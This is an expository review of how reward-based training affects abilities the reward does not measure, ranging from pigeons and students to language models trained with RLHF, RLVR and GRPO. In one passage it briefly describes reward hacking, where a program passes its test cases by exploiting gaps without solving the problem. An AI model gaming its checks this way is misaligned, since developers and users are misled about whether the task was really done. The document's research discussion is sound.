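# Unintended effects of reward-based training on capacities the reward does not measure

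## What reward-based training is and what its reward leaves out

Reward-based training makes a response more likely by following it with a reward, such as food for a pigeon, praise or a sticker for a child, money for a worker, or a numerical score for a language model. Animal trainers and schoolteachers use it, as do practitioners of applied behaviour analysis (ABA), which is best known as a therapy for autistic children. AI companies use it for a growing share of the work of turning a raw language model into a usable product. Any reward depends on only some features of what the learner does, but the training may change other features too.

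Schwartz (1982), in *Reinforcement-Induced Behavioral Stereotypy*, gave undergraduates two keys and rewarded them for pressing each key four times, in any order. Seventy sequences qualified, but the students settled into repeating particular ones, a pattern psychologists call stereotypy. Schwartz then asked for the rule that decided which sequences earned the reward, and having been rewarded for earlier successes made it harder to find. Knowing the rule, or being able to work it out, was an unmeasured capacity, meaning an ability or disposition on which the reward does not depend.

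### The vocabulary of conditioning

OpenStax's *Operant Conditioning*, a textbook chapter, traces the idea behind reward-based training to Edward Thorndike and B. F. Skinner. Thorndike's law of effect holds that animals tend to repeat behaviour that has satisfying consequences. Skinner studied this kind of learning in rats and pigeons from the 1930s and called it operant conditioning.

A reinforcer is any consequence that makes the response before it more likely. A sticker that doesn't change a child's behaviour is therefore not a reinforcer, even if the teacher meant it as one. The contingency is the rule that determines which responses are rewarded; in the key-pressing task, it was "four presses on each key". A learner can satisfy a contingency for weeks without being able to state it. Extinction is the decline of a response after the trainer stops rewarding it. Behaviour often becomes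 more varied during extinction, as it did in Schwartz's students.

A trainer can only reward what the learner already does, and pigeons don't play ping-pong unprompted. So in shaping, the trainer first rewards something vaguely like the target, then only closer approximations, until the bird learns the full behavior. Skinner taught pigeons a version of ping-pong this way.

Generalisation and transfer are easy to confuse. Generalisation is the use of a trained skill in a place that was not part of the training, as when a child who learns in a therapy room to ask for a drink then asks for one at home. Transfer is the effect of one training on learning a later, different task. It can be negative, meaning that the earlier training makes the later task harder, as it did for the students who had to look for the rule.

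### Training a language model on reward

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Reward-based training changes these probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates the training cycle with the question "What is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20?" The cycle runs roughly as follows.

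1. The model produces several answers by drawing tokens at random according to its probabilities. Some end in 77, which is correct, and some do not.
2. A scoring program pulls out the final number and returns 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise.
3. An optimisation algorithm adjusts the model's internal parameters a little, so that the answers that scored 1 become more probable and those that scored 0 less so.
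4. The cycle repeats over many questions, often coming back to the same ones.

The probabilities of all possible answers to a question add up to 1, so raising the probability of rewarded answers lowers the total probability of the others. The answers that become less likely may include correct ones that the model did not sample. This isn't inevitable, because one set of parameters produces every answer and similar answers tend to become more or less likely together, but the scoring does nothing to prevent it.

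The source of the score varies by method. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people say which of two answers they prefer, a second model learns to predict those preferences, and its prediction serves as the reward. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced, replaces the preference model with an automatic check, such as whether a number matches the correct answer or a program passes its tests. Supervised fine-tuning has no reward. It trains the model to imitate example answers token by token, whether or not the model would have produced anything like them. Developers commonly use all of these methods on one model, which makes it hard to say which of them caused a given change. RLVR is the clearest case for studying side effects because its reward rule is written in code, so anyone can read it to see what it ignores.

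*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm for the adjustment in step 3. GRPO scores each answer against the other answers to the same question by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose the model draws eight answers and two are right. The average reward is 0.25, so each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every score is zero and the question has no effect on the model. Two right answers get the same score whether they use quite different methods or are word-for-word copies.

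Designers know that this kind of optimisation can drag a model away from things it used to do well, and many recipes therefore subtract a penalty from the reward. The quantity to maximise becomes

expected reward − β × D(trained model, starting model),

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as, and β sets how much that movement costs. This is the nearest thing in the standard recipe to insurance for unmeasured capacities. It is blunt insurance: the penalty falls on welcome changes and unwelcome ones alike, and the training computes it only on the questions it uses. RLVR recipes sometimes leave it out.

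### Counting successes over many tries

Much of the evidence about language models comes in the form of a statistic called pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. If each answer is correct with probability p, independently of the others, then all k fail with probability (1−p)^k, and so

pass@k = 1 − (1−p)^k.

If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each independent try (p = 0.05), its chance of solving it at least once is 5% with one try (k = 1), about 40% with 10 tries and about 96% with 64.

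The formula also shows when reward can affect what a model learns. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question. If the model had a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt (p = 0.05), about 96% of such groups would contain at least one success to reinforce. With p = 0.0001, only 0.6% would, so training would almost never have a success to reinforce.

In practice nobody knows p. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, warned against estimating it from a handful of samples and plugging the estimate into the formula. The result comes out too low on average, because the curve flattens as p rises and a lucky draw adds less than an unlucky one takes away. They drew n = 200 answers, counted the c correct ones, and worked out the chance that k answers picked from the 200 would include at least one success:

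1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways of choosing k things from n.

On a single problem, pass@1 and pass@k always move in the same direction, since both depend only on p. Over a set of problems the averages can come apart. Here is an invented case with two problems:

| | p on problem A | p on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.05 | 17.5% | 98% |
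| After training | 0.90 | 0 | 45% | 50% |

The model has more than doubled its score by the usual measure, but it has lost a problem that it could solve before, given enough tries. Very small drops in the success rate p can cause this. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) gives the example of a problem whose success rate drops from 1% to 0.01%. Pass@1 on that problem barely changes, while pass@256 falls from 92% to 2.5%.

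Pass@k counts successes, so it needs care as a measure of diversity collapse, a fall in the variety of a model's answers. Researchers often read higher pass@1 with lower pass@k at large k as a sign of such a collapse, but a model that solves every problem by the same method every time scores 100% at every k while showing no variety. Lucky guesses can also inflate pass@k, at least in mathematics, where the check covers only the final answer. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) checked the reasoning by hand on the hardest grade-school problems that their models could still solve. The base model (the model before the training under study) had solved 25 of these, and in 24 cases at least one of its correct answers rested on sound reasoning. For the model after RLVR, the figure was 23 of 25. Guessing therefore explains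 little of the score on such problems. On harder competition problems, the samples were tiny and the share of sound solutions was somewhat lower.

### What a reward can miss

A reward can fail to depend on a capacity for quite different reasons, and the remedies differ accordingly.

Sometimes training doesn't test a capacity at all. For example, if a check gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, "I don't know" earns the same as a confident wrong answer. A guess with any chance of being right therefore earns more on average than admitting ignorance. The reward doesn't measure calibration, which is how closely a learner's confidence matches how often it is right. A trainer who cares about calibration has to add a test for it.

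In other cases the reward does test the capacity, but only in the training setting. A therapist who praises a child for greeting her can see whether the child greets that adult in that room. More lessons of the same kind won't show whether the child greets a neighbour, so someone has to check that directly or train in more places. Training can still improve a capacity in settings where the reward doesn't test it. *DeepSeekMath* applied reward only to questions from two English-language collections of mathematics problems, written to be solved by step-by-step reasoning in words. The model improved on every benchmark in the comparison, including those in Chinese and those that allowed tools. All of these benchmarks were mathematical, so the new settings were not very far from the training setting. Lambert writes cautiously that, in general, the gains carry over to unseen questions and to "(some)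 domains".

Variety is a harder case because it is a property of a set of responses rather than of any single response. If a trainer rewards each sequence of eight key presses on its own merits, the hundredth repetition of a sequence gets the same reward as the first, however carefully the trainer judges each one. The same holds for a model's answers under GRPO, which compares the answers in a group only by their scores. To reward variety, a trainer has to make the reward depend on several responses together, for instance by rewarding a sequence only if it differs from the previous one.

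These effects differ from reward hacking, in which the learner earns the reward without doing the intended task. The standard example is a program that passes all its test cases by exploiting gaps in them, without solving the problem. In reward hacking, the reward doesn't accurately measure the task. Here it does, since Schwartz's students did exactly what he paid them for, and a model that answers 77 by the same route every time has the sum right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes solutions that pass the check without being correct as the "only failure mode" of RLVR. That may be a fair description of the check, but applied to the training it assumes that if the reward is accurate, nothing else of value has changed, which is the point in dispute.

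There are two disputes about reward-based training. The first is about what happens to the capacities the reward doesn't measure. They might shrink, improve, stay as they were, or merely stop showing while the reward is in force, and the answer may differ from one capacity to another. The second is about justification. A trainer who can't test for every side effect needs some reason to think that the untested ones are tolerable. The reason might be a record of good outcomes, a check on the particular capacities that people worry about, or a comprehensiveness claim, which is the claim that the trainer's model of behaviour already accounts for everything the training could affect. Skinner's wider claims for his science are the best-known source of arguments of this last kind. A comprehensiveness claim would settle a great deal if it were true, but it is hard to establish because it covers so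 much.

### How far the learners are alike

Evidence on these questions comes from pigeons, students, autistic children and language models, and the meaning of "reward" varies somewhat among them.

The most obvious difference is where the learner starts. In classical reinforcement learning, as Lambert notes, a program begins with random behaviour and learns everything from reward. A language model starts reward-based training with many abilities it gained from pretraining on an enormous body of text. The training can therefore disturb those abilities, and what looks like new learning may be an existing ability brought out. One large advantage of pretraining is that researchers can save the base model and test it next to the trained version on the same problems, which they can't do with a child.

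People also use language to tell themselves rules about what earns the reward, and they follow these rules even when they are wrong. Hayes, Dixon and colleagues compared people with animals on schedules of reward and found no dramatic difference when the exposure was brief. They attributed the usual differences to people's ability to work out accurate rules for themselves. Instructions from others can make people insensitive to what actually earns the reward, and the experiments in *Instructional Influence on Human Performance* studied people affected in this way. A language model also takes instructions in words, so in this respect it is arguably more like a person than an animal.

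*Failure To Produce Response Variability With Reinforcement* (Schwartz, 1982) suggested that a reinforcer both informs and pleases, and that the pleasure motivates repetition. For a language model, the reward is a number used to adjust its parameters. The model usually doesn't receive that number as input, and the update rule contains no term for hunger or boredom. With animals, by contrast, researchers usually take for granted what the reward function is, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. According to the same source, human learning from reward also draws on working memory and memories of particular events, and reinforcement-learning algorithms can mimic these processes closely enough to mislead researchers.

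So a finding about one kind of learner applies to another only to the extent that its explanation does. Students might stop exploring because payment has made the task feel like work, which would give us little reason to expect the same effect from GRPO. But they might instead stop because the experimenter scored each response separately and repeating a response earned as much as trying a new one, and that explanation could also apply to the pigeon and the model.

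## The view that rewarding successes makes behaviour repetitive and hinders rule discovery

Barry Schwartz, who ran the key-pressing experiments with undergraduates, thought they showed a general hazard of teaching by reward. People who are rewarded for succeeding tend to repeat whatever succeeded, and on his account this makes them worse at working out why it succeeded. Part of this idea predates his experiments, since psychologists already knew that a method that works can keep people from noticing a better one. The standard demonstration of this effect used jars of water.

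### Water jars

In *Mechanization in Problem Solving* (1942), the psychologist Abraham Luchins gave people a series of puzzles about measuring water with three jars, A, B and C. For example, if A holds 21 units, B holds 127 and C holds 3, you can measure exactly 100 by filling B, then pouring from it into A once and into C twice, which leaves 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100. Several puzzles in a row could be solved with the same formula, B − A − 2C.

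Then he gave a puzzle in which A holds 23, B holds 49, C holds 3 and the target is 20. The recipe still works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20), but filling A and pouring off C is much quicker. Most people who had practised the recipe used it again, while people without the practice mostly took the short way. In another puzzle the jars held 28, 76 and 3 and the target was 25. Here the recipe gives 42, but the short way works (28 − 3 = 25). Many of the practised people couldn't solve this puzzle at all, so the practice had stopped them from finding even a simple solution.

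Luchins's result supports Schwartz's case by showing that repeated success with one method can keep people from noticing an obvious alternative. It also poses a problem for him, because nobody paid Luchins's participants to use the method. Getting the answer right may well be a reinforcer by the textbook definition, but then nearly all successful practice counts as reward-based training, and the hazard is not specific to rewards such as stickers, points and food. To attribute the effect to the reward, an experimenter needs a comparison group that practises just as much without it.

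### Pigeons crossing a grid of lights

Schwartz (1980), in *Development Of Complex, Stereotyped Behavior In Pigeons*, gave 12 pigeons two keys and a five-by-five grid of lights. A peck on one key moved the light down a row, and a peck on the other moved it across a column. The light started at the top left, and the bird got food if it reached the bottom right, which took four pecks on each key. A fifth peck on either key ended the trial without food. The number of routes is the number of ways to choose which four of the eight pecks go to the first key:

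8! / (4! × 4!) = 40,320 / 576 = 70.

All 70 routes earned equal rewards, but each of the 12 birds developed its own dominant sequence. When Schwartz stopped the food, the sequences became much more varied.

A pigeon may repeat one sequence simply because that is the least demanding way to avoid errors. A bird that pecked the two keys at random, with equal chances, would reach the corner on only 70 of every 256 trials, or about 27%. A bird that had learned any one of the 70 successful sequences perfectly would get food every time. Rotating among the sequences would earn just as much food, but the bird would have to keep track of the light's position to avoid a fifth peck on either key.

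Schwartz proposed that reward had helped to join the eight pecks into a single complex unit of behaviour, so that the bird no longer responded separately to each position of the light, much as a practised typist types "the" without choosing each letter. Another experiment in the series gives this idea qualified support. When Schwartz took away the lights, the birds performed worse, so they must have been relying on the lights to some extent. Their performance partly recovered with extended training, so they could produce the sequence to some degree without the lights.

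The birds also learned to start with a required pair of pecks, either left-left or left-right, when food depended on it, so reward could shape part of a sequence as well as strengthen the whole. They did not master a task that required each sequence to differ from the one before, and Schwartz found the same failure in untrained pigeons in 1982.

### Seven experiments with students

Experimenters can't ask pigeons about any rules they might be looking for, so the work with students, unlike the pigeon work, could address whether repetition hinders understanding. Schwartz used 115 undergraduates in seven experiments, or about 16 per experiment, so the groups he compared were small.

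The first two experiments reproduced the pigeon findings on repetition and extinction. In the third, Schwartz rewarded only a subclass of the 70 sequences, and the students settled into sequences from that subclass. The condition for reward thus determined which sequences they could settle into, although it did not require them to repeat any sequence.

None of this is yet a criticism of reward, because a student whose job is to earn points, and who has found a sequence that earns one every time, has no obvious reason to try another. Repeating what works doesn't show a lack of intelligence either, just as it doesn't when people take the same route to work for years.

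In Experiment IV, Schwartz instead told students to find the rule that determined whether a sequence earned the reward, and stereotypy did not develop. This result limits the view, and later discussions sometimes give it too little weight. If reward strengthened successful responses regardless of what the learner was trying to do, the instruction shouldn't have made such a difference. Students seem to have repeated themselves when they thought the task was to earn rewards, but varied their presses when they thought it was to find the rule.

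Experiment V, which gave the paper its subtitle, *How Not To Teach People To Discover Rules*, is the one in which earlier rewards made the rule harder to find. Telling students to find the rule kept those with no earlier rewards from becoming repetitive, but students who had already been rewarded still did worse than them when given the same instruction.

In Experiment VI, Schwartz made the reward depend on variety, and the students varied their sequences as little as they could while still meeting the requirement. For example, if a sequence earned a point only when it differed from the last one, a student could keep earning points by alternating between two sequences. Schwartz called such patterns "higher-order stereotypies" because the student repeats a pattern of sequences rather than a single sequence. A trainer who wants real exploration would have to define it carefully.

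In Experiment VII, Schwartz found that a history of reward interfered with rule discovery whether or not the reward contingencies still operated during the search. This addressed an objection to Experiment V, that students with such a history might have searched badly because they were still trying to earn points and a failed test could lose them one. That can't be the whole explanation, so something must have carried over from the earlier training. This is more troubling for teachers, because removing rewards when students need to think may not undo their effect, at least over the length of an experiment.

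What carried over is less clear. Students with a history of reward have had more rewards than students who start fresh, but they have also spent more time at the keys, grown more used to one sequence, and formed more opinions about the task. They may also be more bored. Comparing the two groups can't separate the effects of these differences.

### How a working sequence can hide the rule

In Schwartz's explanation, reward encourages people to repeat what has worked, and repetition binds the presses of a successful sequence into a single unit. But the rule, "four presses on each key", is about the number of presses within the sequence. Somebody who treats LLLLRRRR (four left presses, then four right) as one unit has little occasion to vary the counts or the order and see what happens.

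Repeating a successful sequence can give a student less information about the rule than trying a new one. Suppose a student has just earned a point with LLLLRRRR and is considering three possible rules.

| Sequence tried next | If only LLLLRRRR pays | If any sequence starting with left pays | If any sequence with four presses on each key pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLLLRRRR | Point | Point | Point |
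| LRLRLRLR | No point | Point | Point |
| RRRRLLLL | No point | No point | Point |

Repeating LLLLRRRR earns a point under every rule, so the student learns nothing from the point, however often it comes. RRRRLLLL is the most useful of the three for confirming the true rule, because it earns a point only under that rule. But a student who believes that only LLLLRRRR earns points will expect RRRRLLLL to fail, so the trial that could correct the belief looks like a waste of a point. The difficulty continues after the student finds the right rule, because checking that the counts matter requires pressing one key a fifth time and expecting to get nothing.

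I think the view is most persuasive in its general form, which applies well beyond key presses. A child who earns a star for each correct sum might notice that writing a zero on the end of a number multiplies it by ten. This always works on a worksheet of whole numbers, so the child keeps earning stars. The method fails only when someone asks for ten times 2.5 and the child answers 2.50. The stars were an accurate measure of the sums on the worksheet, but they gave the child no reason to look for a sum that would break the method.

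There is a simpler explanation of the interference, though. According to *Intermittent consequences and problem solving* (Heltzer and Vyse, 1994), Schwartz later asked his students how to earn points, and most answered that their own sequence was the only one that worked. Heltzer and Vyse write, "They had mistaken a sufficient solution for a necessary one." If students still believed this when they searched for a rule, it could have slowed them down without any change in their general approach to problems. A teacher could also correct the belief simply by telling them that many sequences work.

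Testing people on a different task can help show whether reward gave them a false belief or changed their approach, since a mistake about one set of keys shouldn't matter in an unrelated task. *The Experimental Synthesis Of Behavior* (Schwartz, 1988) described four experiments of this kind. A history of reward for particular successful patterns could impair performance on later tasks that differed substantially from the pretraining. This is the best evidence for the broad version of Schwartz's view, that reward makes people worse investigators rather than just misinforming them about one apparatus.

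In the same chapter, Schwartz acknowledged that his pretraining combined reward with a contingency that produces highly stereotyped behaviour, so either could be responsible for the harm. A teacher should use less reward if reward itself does the damage, but can keep the rewards and change the exercises if the damage comes from repeatedly rewarding the same pattern. Schwartz nevertheless concluded that if teaching by reward became widespread enough, intelligent variation might disappear as a feature of human behaviour that needs explaining. This conclusion belongs with the philosophical argument about behaviourism that he made with Hugh Lacey, and it goes far beyond the evidence from students performing a two-key task.

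### A failed replication

Steele, Hayes and Brownstein (1990), in *Reinforcement, stereotypy, and rule discovery*, followed up Schwartz's results by comparing three groups of college students. During pretraining, one group earned rewards by pressing two keys in a particular sequence, while a second group received rewards that did not depend on what they pressed. The third group had no pretraining. All three groups then worked on problems in which they had to discover what earned the reward. Every problem required four presses on each key and had a further requirement of its own.

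The two pretrained groups showed equal levels of stereotypy. All three groups solved the same number of problems and needed the same number of trials to solve them. Steele and colleagues suggested that repetition in this kind of task may come from repeated exposure to the task and may have little to do with rewarding success.

This conflicts with Schwartz on two points, and the evidence is stronger on one than on the other. The first is the cause of the repetition. Rewards that arrive regardless of behaviour are an imperfect control, because they still arrive just after the student has done something. In 1948 Skinner gave pigeons food at regular intervals whatever they did, and the birds developed odd repetitive routines. He argued that the food had accidentally reinforced whatever each bird happened to be doing. Later researchers disputed that explanation for the pigeons, as Heltzer and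 Vyse note, but experiments with people have produced similar "superstitious" behaviour. The students with non-contingent rewards might therefore have become repetitive through accidental reinforcement. Exposure alone also does not easily explain why, in other experiments on students crossing a grid for points, repetition was greatest when every success was rewarded.

The accidental-reinforcement argument does not help Schwartz on rule discovery. The students without pretraining had no earlier rewards of either sort and no practice at the keys, yet they did no better than the others. If a history of reward reliably damages the search for rules, they should have done better.

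Differences in procedure may account for some of the conflict. The problems that Steele and colleagues set always required four presses on each key. Students who had already learned to press that way would have known part of every solution, and this advantage could have masked some interference. But the two effects would have had to cancel almost exactly to leave all three groups level, which seems unlikely. The pretraining may also have differed. Schwartz accepted any of 70 sequences, so a student who concluded that only one worked was mistaken. If Steele and colleagues rewarded just one sequence, that conclusion was correct, and the student had no false belief to carry into the next task.

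Other laboratories have also seen the repetition in most of their students, so that finding is well established. The claim that earlier reward hinders later discovery rests on several of Schwartz's own experiments, which used small groups, and it failed in the one study that added both comparison groups. This is too little evidence for a general law of reward, but the claim shouldn't be dismissed, because the effect may occur only under narrow conditions that Steele and colleagues missed.

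### Later tests of the explanation

Grabitz and Hammerl, in *Transfer Effects as a Function of Sequential and Quantitative Schedule Constraints*, report that Gross and Gutman (1988) found negative transfer, but that it was not strongly related to whether students' behaviour had become stereotyped beforehand or to whether they had been rewarded for every success or only some. This would be surprising if repeating a fixed sequence caused the negative transfer.

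Grabitz and Hammerl's own experiment used video games as the reward. Each of 64 students at the University of Düsseldorf first chose freely among three games for half an hour. In the next half hour, the control group continued as before. A second group had to play one particular game to gain access to another. A third group had no such condition but received part of its game time only at the end. The fourth group had the same condition as the second but got only half as much access in return, so these students would have had to play the required game more than they naturally did to keep playing the other as much as usual.

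Afterwards all the students tried to work out which button went with which pattern of lights and to find hidden three-button sequences. The two groups that had worked for access to a game got 80% and 78% correct on the lights, compared with 67% for the controls and 72% for the group with delayed game time. They also found slightly more of the hidden sequences, but the difference was not statistically significant.

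Grabitz and Hammerl gave four of the ten sequence problems no solution for at least the first 26 trials, to see how widely the students would search when every answer was marked wrong. There are 27 possible sequences of three buttons. Over 27 trials, the controls' average works out at about 18 different sequences, while the students who had worked for access tried about 21. Earlier contingent reward had made people more varied here, which is the reverse of what Schwartz found. Grabitz and Hammerl tentatively explained this by saying that a contingency gives people control over what happens to them.

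The experiment rules out the idea that making a reward depend on behaviour is harmful in itself. It doesn't refute Schwartz, because choosing among video games is very different from producing one eight-press sequence hundreds of times. If Schwartz's students were harmed, something more specific in their training must have caused it, and the narrow, repeated pattern he identified in 1988 is an obvious candidate.

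Heltzer and Vyse studied the link between repetition and misunderstanding. They gave 24 students a grid much like the pigeons' and told them to focus on discovering how to earn points rather than on how many they earned. The students got course credit regardless of their performance. Over five sessions of 50 trials each, one group earned a point for every correct route, another for every second correct route, and a third for a random half of them. At the end, each student wrote down what they had to do to earn points.

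With a point for every correct route, one student in eight described a requirement that didn't exist, such as having to pass through a certain square. With a point for every second route, two in eight did, and with random points, six in eight did. The groups did not differ in how repetitive they were. After 250 trials of consistent reward, few of these students had invented a false rule, whereas most of Schwartz's had. The instruction to look for a rule from the start probably explains much of the difference, which is consistent with his Experiment IV.

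Unlike in that experiment, some of these students became highly repetitive despite the instruction. Two of those who earned a point every time used a favourite route on more than 40 of the 50 trials in three of the sessions. A student choosing evenly among the 70 routes would use each one less than once a session on average. But repetition was not linked to false rules. In the group with random points, the only two students who gave an accurate account were also the two most repetitive.

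Heltzer and Vyse explained this sensibly. When points come at random, a student who keeps changing routes can always find some pattern in which routes earned them. A student who holds the route constant, as in an ordinary experiment, and gets a point on about half of twenty tries can see that the route doesn't determine the points. A student who earned a point on every second success had another reason to repeat. This student varied the routes in the first two sessions, worked out that every other success earned a point regardless of the route, and then stopped varying them.

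The groups had eight students each. None of the students had a separate history of reward before they began to search, so the study can't show whether such a history does damage. It does show that the same repetitive record can come from someone who has misunderstood the task, someone who is testing it carefully, or someone who has already finished with it. An experimenter who wants to know whether reward has narrowed a person's understanding has to ask what the person understands.

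A much larger recent project, *Can Cognitive Discovery Be Incentivized With Money?* (Osborn Popp, Newell and colleagues, 2025), bears on the related question of whether the prospect of a reward affects discovery as it happens. It used a classic task with eight cards that differ in shape, size and colour. The cards fall into two groups of four, and by coincidence there are again 70 ways to divide them. Some divisions follow a simple rule, such as "large objects are in group A". Others need two features, or a rule with an exception. The hardest have no simple rule, so people have to memorise them.

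In the first experiment, 418 people guessed the group of each card twice, with feedback, and then took a test on all eight cards. Good answers on the test raised their chance of a $10 bonus. A perfect score gave a 1 in 16 chance under the weakest incentive and a higher chance under stronger ones. In this experiment and four more, the incentive had no effect on how well people discovered the rules. In a sixth experiment, people were given the rule and only had to apply it to a display of 24 cards. There the incentive had a large effect on response times and a small one on performance.

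Raising the stakes therefore neither increased nor suppressed discovery. This may be partly because of how Osborn Popp and colleagues designed the first experiment. Guesses during the learning phase did not affect the bonus, so participants could learn from a wrong guess without losing any of it. In Schwartz's pretraining, a failed sequence meant a lost reward. His explanation would predict that reward hinders rule discovery in his design but has little or no such effect in theirs. The project had several hundred participants and could have tested his central claim far better than the original experiments did, but unfortunately it included no group with a long history of reward for one successful pattern.

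### Rats that go on working for spoiled food

Research on habits offers a different example of rewarded behaviour that continues after the reason for it has gone. In 1982 the psychologist Christopher Adams trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, with some rats earning 100 pellets and others 500. For some of the rats, he then paired the pellets with an injection that caused illness, until those rats would no longer eat them. Finally, he gave the rats the lever again, but pressing it no longer produced pellets.

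Because the dispenser was empty, a rat could not learn during the test that the lever now led to something unpleasant. To press less, it had to combine two things it already knew, that pressing produces pellets and that pellets are no longer worth having. Rats that had been rewarded for 100 presses pressed less after the pellets lost their value, but rats that had been rewarded for 500 pressed about as much as rats whose pellets had kept their value.

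Psychologists usually describe this as a change from goal-directed action, which depends on wanting the outcome, to habit, in which seeing the lever is enough to trigger the press. The capacity at risk is the ability to stop when an action no longer serves its purpose. Training never tested this ability because the pellets were always worth having. Adams's result also shows that the amount of training can matter as much as the kind, since both groups of rats worked for the same reward under the same rule. But the rats that trained longer had both more rewards and more practice, so the experiment can't show which of the two made them inflexible. Steele and colleagues raised the same problem about the students.

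Researchers have found it hard to show that longer training makes people's actions less sensitive to the value of the outcome. Sanne de Wit and colleagues (2018) reported five failed attempts, using variants of four published procedures. Two of these repeated the only published study that had found the effect in people at that time, and two of the other three had people respond to avoid something unpleasant. Four laboratories later ran a preregistered test, with methods and analysis fixed in advance, and also found no overall effect of the amount of training. An exploratory analysis hinted at an effect that depended on how stressed the participants were, which would need a separate test.

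People probably do form habits, since many have typed an old password weeks after changing it. A few days of button-pressing in a laboratory may be too little training to produce a habit, or participants who know they are in an experiment may pay closer attention than they would at home to instructions about what is now worth having. Either way, applying Adams's findings in rats to rewarded schoolchildren or employees requires evidence that these experiments have not yet provided.

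## The view that reward can also train variety and generalisation

Behaviour analysts, the researchers and therapists who work in Skinner's tradition, hold that reward strengthens whatever it depends on. They take such narrow results to show only that the reward depended on a narrow requirement. On this view, Schwartz could have got variety from his students by making the points depend on it. Likewise, a child who greets people only in the therapy room probably does so because nobody rewarded greetings anywhere else.

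If reward can train variety, a trainer should be able to raise or lower variety by changing the rule for earning reward while keeping the amount of reward the same. *Reinforced Variability in Animals and People* (2004), by the psychologist Allen Neuringer, reviews several experiments that found this. Armando Machado's pigeons, for example, varied their behaviour about as much as each rule required, and how often they got food made almost no difference.

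Ross and Neuringer had three groups of college students draw rectangles on a computer screen. Each group earned points for repeating a different feature (size, position or shape) while varying the other two. All three groups learned to do this, although most of the students couldn't say why some rectangles earned points and others didn't. So awarding or withholding points can make one feature of behaviour consistent and two others variable, even when the learner hasn't worked out the rule.

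### Pigeons that had to vary

For a few years, Schwartz seemed to have a counterexample to the view that reward strengthens whatever it depends on. In 1982 he gave pigeons the task of pecking each of two keys four times in any order, but a sequence earned food only if it differed from the one before. Alternating between two sequences would have earned food every time. None of the untrained birds produced more than a few different sequences or earned more than half of the possible food. Schwartz then taught the same birds to alternate between two particular sequences and put them back on the first task. They failed again, repeating sequences even though repetition lost them food.

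Suzanne Page and Neuringer replied in 1985 that the task had penalised variety. They simulated a bird that pecked at random, and it earned food on 29% of trials, somewhat less than the real pigeons, because it broke the four-per-key rule on the rest. A pigeon that became more random in response to Schwartz's contingency would therefore have earned less food.

A second flaw was that a bird could earn food regularly with only one sequence. It could alternate between its favourite, LLLLRRRR, and the error LLLLL, in which the fifth left peck ended the trial. The favourite would always differ from the trial before, so it would always earn food. The bird would then get food on half its trials, which is as much as any of Schwartz's birds earned.

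Page and Neuringer dropped the rule that required four pecks on each key. Any sequence of eight pecks now earned food if it differed from recent ones, and the birds succeeded on more than 90% of trials.

Their contingency is called a lag schedule. Under Lag N, a sequence earns food only if it differs from each of the last N sequences. A bird on Lag 3 that has just pecked LLRR, LRLR and RRRR gets food for anything except those three. If there are M possible sequences and the bird pecks each key at random with equal chances, the probability of passing is

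(1 − 1/M)^N.

| Pecks per sequence | Possible sequences (M) | Random pecking passes Lag 3 | Random pecking passes Lag 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 82% | 4% |
| 6 | 64 | 95% | 46% |
| 8 | 256 | 99% | 82% |

Page and Neuringer went as far as Lag 50 with eight-peck sequences, and the pigeons' pecking came close to random. A pigeon probably cannot remember its last 50 sequences. In another experiment, they kept the schedule at Lag 3 and lengthened the sequences from four pecks to six and then eight. Longer sequences should have been harder for a bird that relied on memory, but the pigeons did better with them, as the table predicts for random pecking.

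Missed rewards alone might have produced this variety. A bird on a lag schedule gets no food when it repeats itself, and behaviour often becomes more varied when rewards stop. Page and Neuringer tested this with a yoked control. They recorded which trials had earned each bird food, and in a separate phase they fed the same bird on those same trials, whatever it pecked. The birds' variety fell significantly even though they missed the same rewards, and they tended to repeat easy sequences such as eight pecks on one key.

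The birds could also learn when to vary. Page and Neuringer rewarded them for repeating the sequence LRRLL when the keys were blue and for varying their sequences when the keys were red. The birds did each on cue, and they reversed their behaviour when the experimenters swapped the colours. By 1988 Schwartz had accepted that reward could make pigeons respond in a nearly random way.

People may meet a demand for variety differently from pigeons. According to Souza, Pontes and Abreu-Rodrigues (2012), Schwartz's students passed a Lag 50 requirement almost perfectly, and all of them reported using systematic rules. A pigeon presumably can't follow such rules and scatters its pecks instead, but a student can satisfy the schedule just as well by working through the possibilities in order, without any spontaneity.

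### Whether variety is what the reward strengthens

In *A Critical Review of the Support for Variability as an Operant Dimension*, Nergaard and Holth (2020) accept that lag schedules produce variety. They doubt that the reward strengthens variety itself, the way it can strengthen pressing a lever harder or faster.

Part of their case comes from the 1985 experiments. In the first, the birds earned far more food without the four-per-key rule, but the percentage of different sequences in a session was almost the same with or without it. In the second, which followed Schwartz's procedure more closely, variety was higher with the rule. Page and Neuringer's explanation was that Lag 1 was so easy to satisfy that the birds didn't need to vary much. That is reasonable, but it means that the rise in food to over 90% of trials shouldn't count as a rise in variety. The stricter lags and the yoked control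 provide better evidence.

Page and Neuringer had also added a half-second pause after each peck in most of their experiments, which Schwartz had not. This difference mattered. In a study by Morris that Nergaard and Holth describe, pigeons had to produce four-peck sequences that differed from their last two. When the pigeons could peck freely, fewer than 32% of the sequences met the requirement. A forced two-second pause after each peck raised this to about 75%, compared with the 88% or so that random pecking would have achieved. Nobody has fully explained why the pause has such a large effect.

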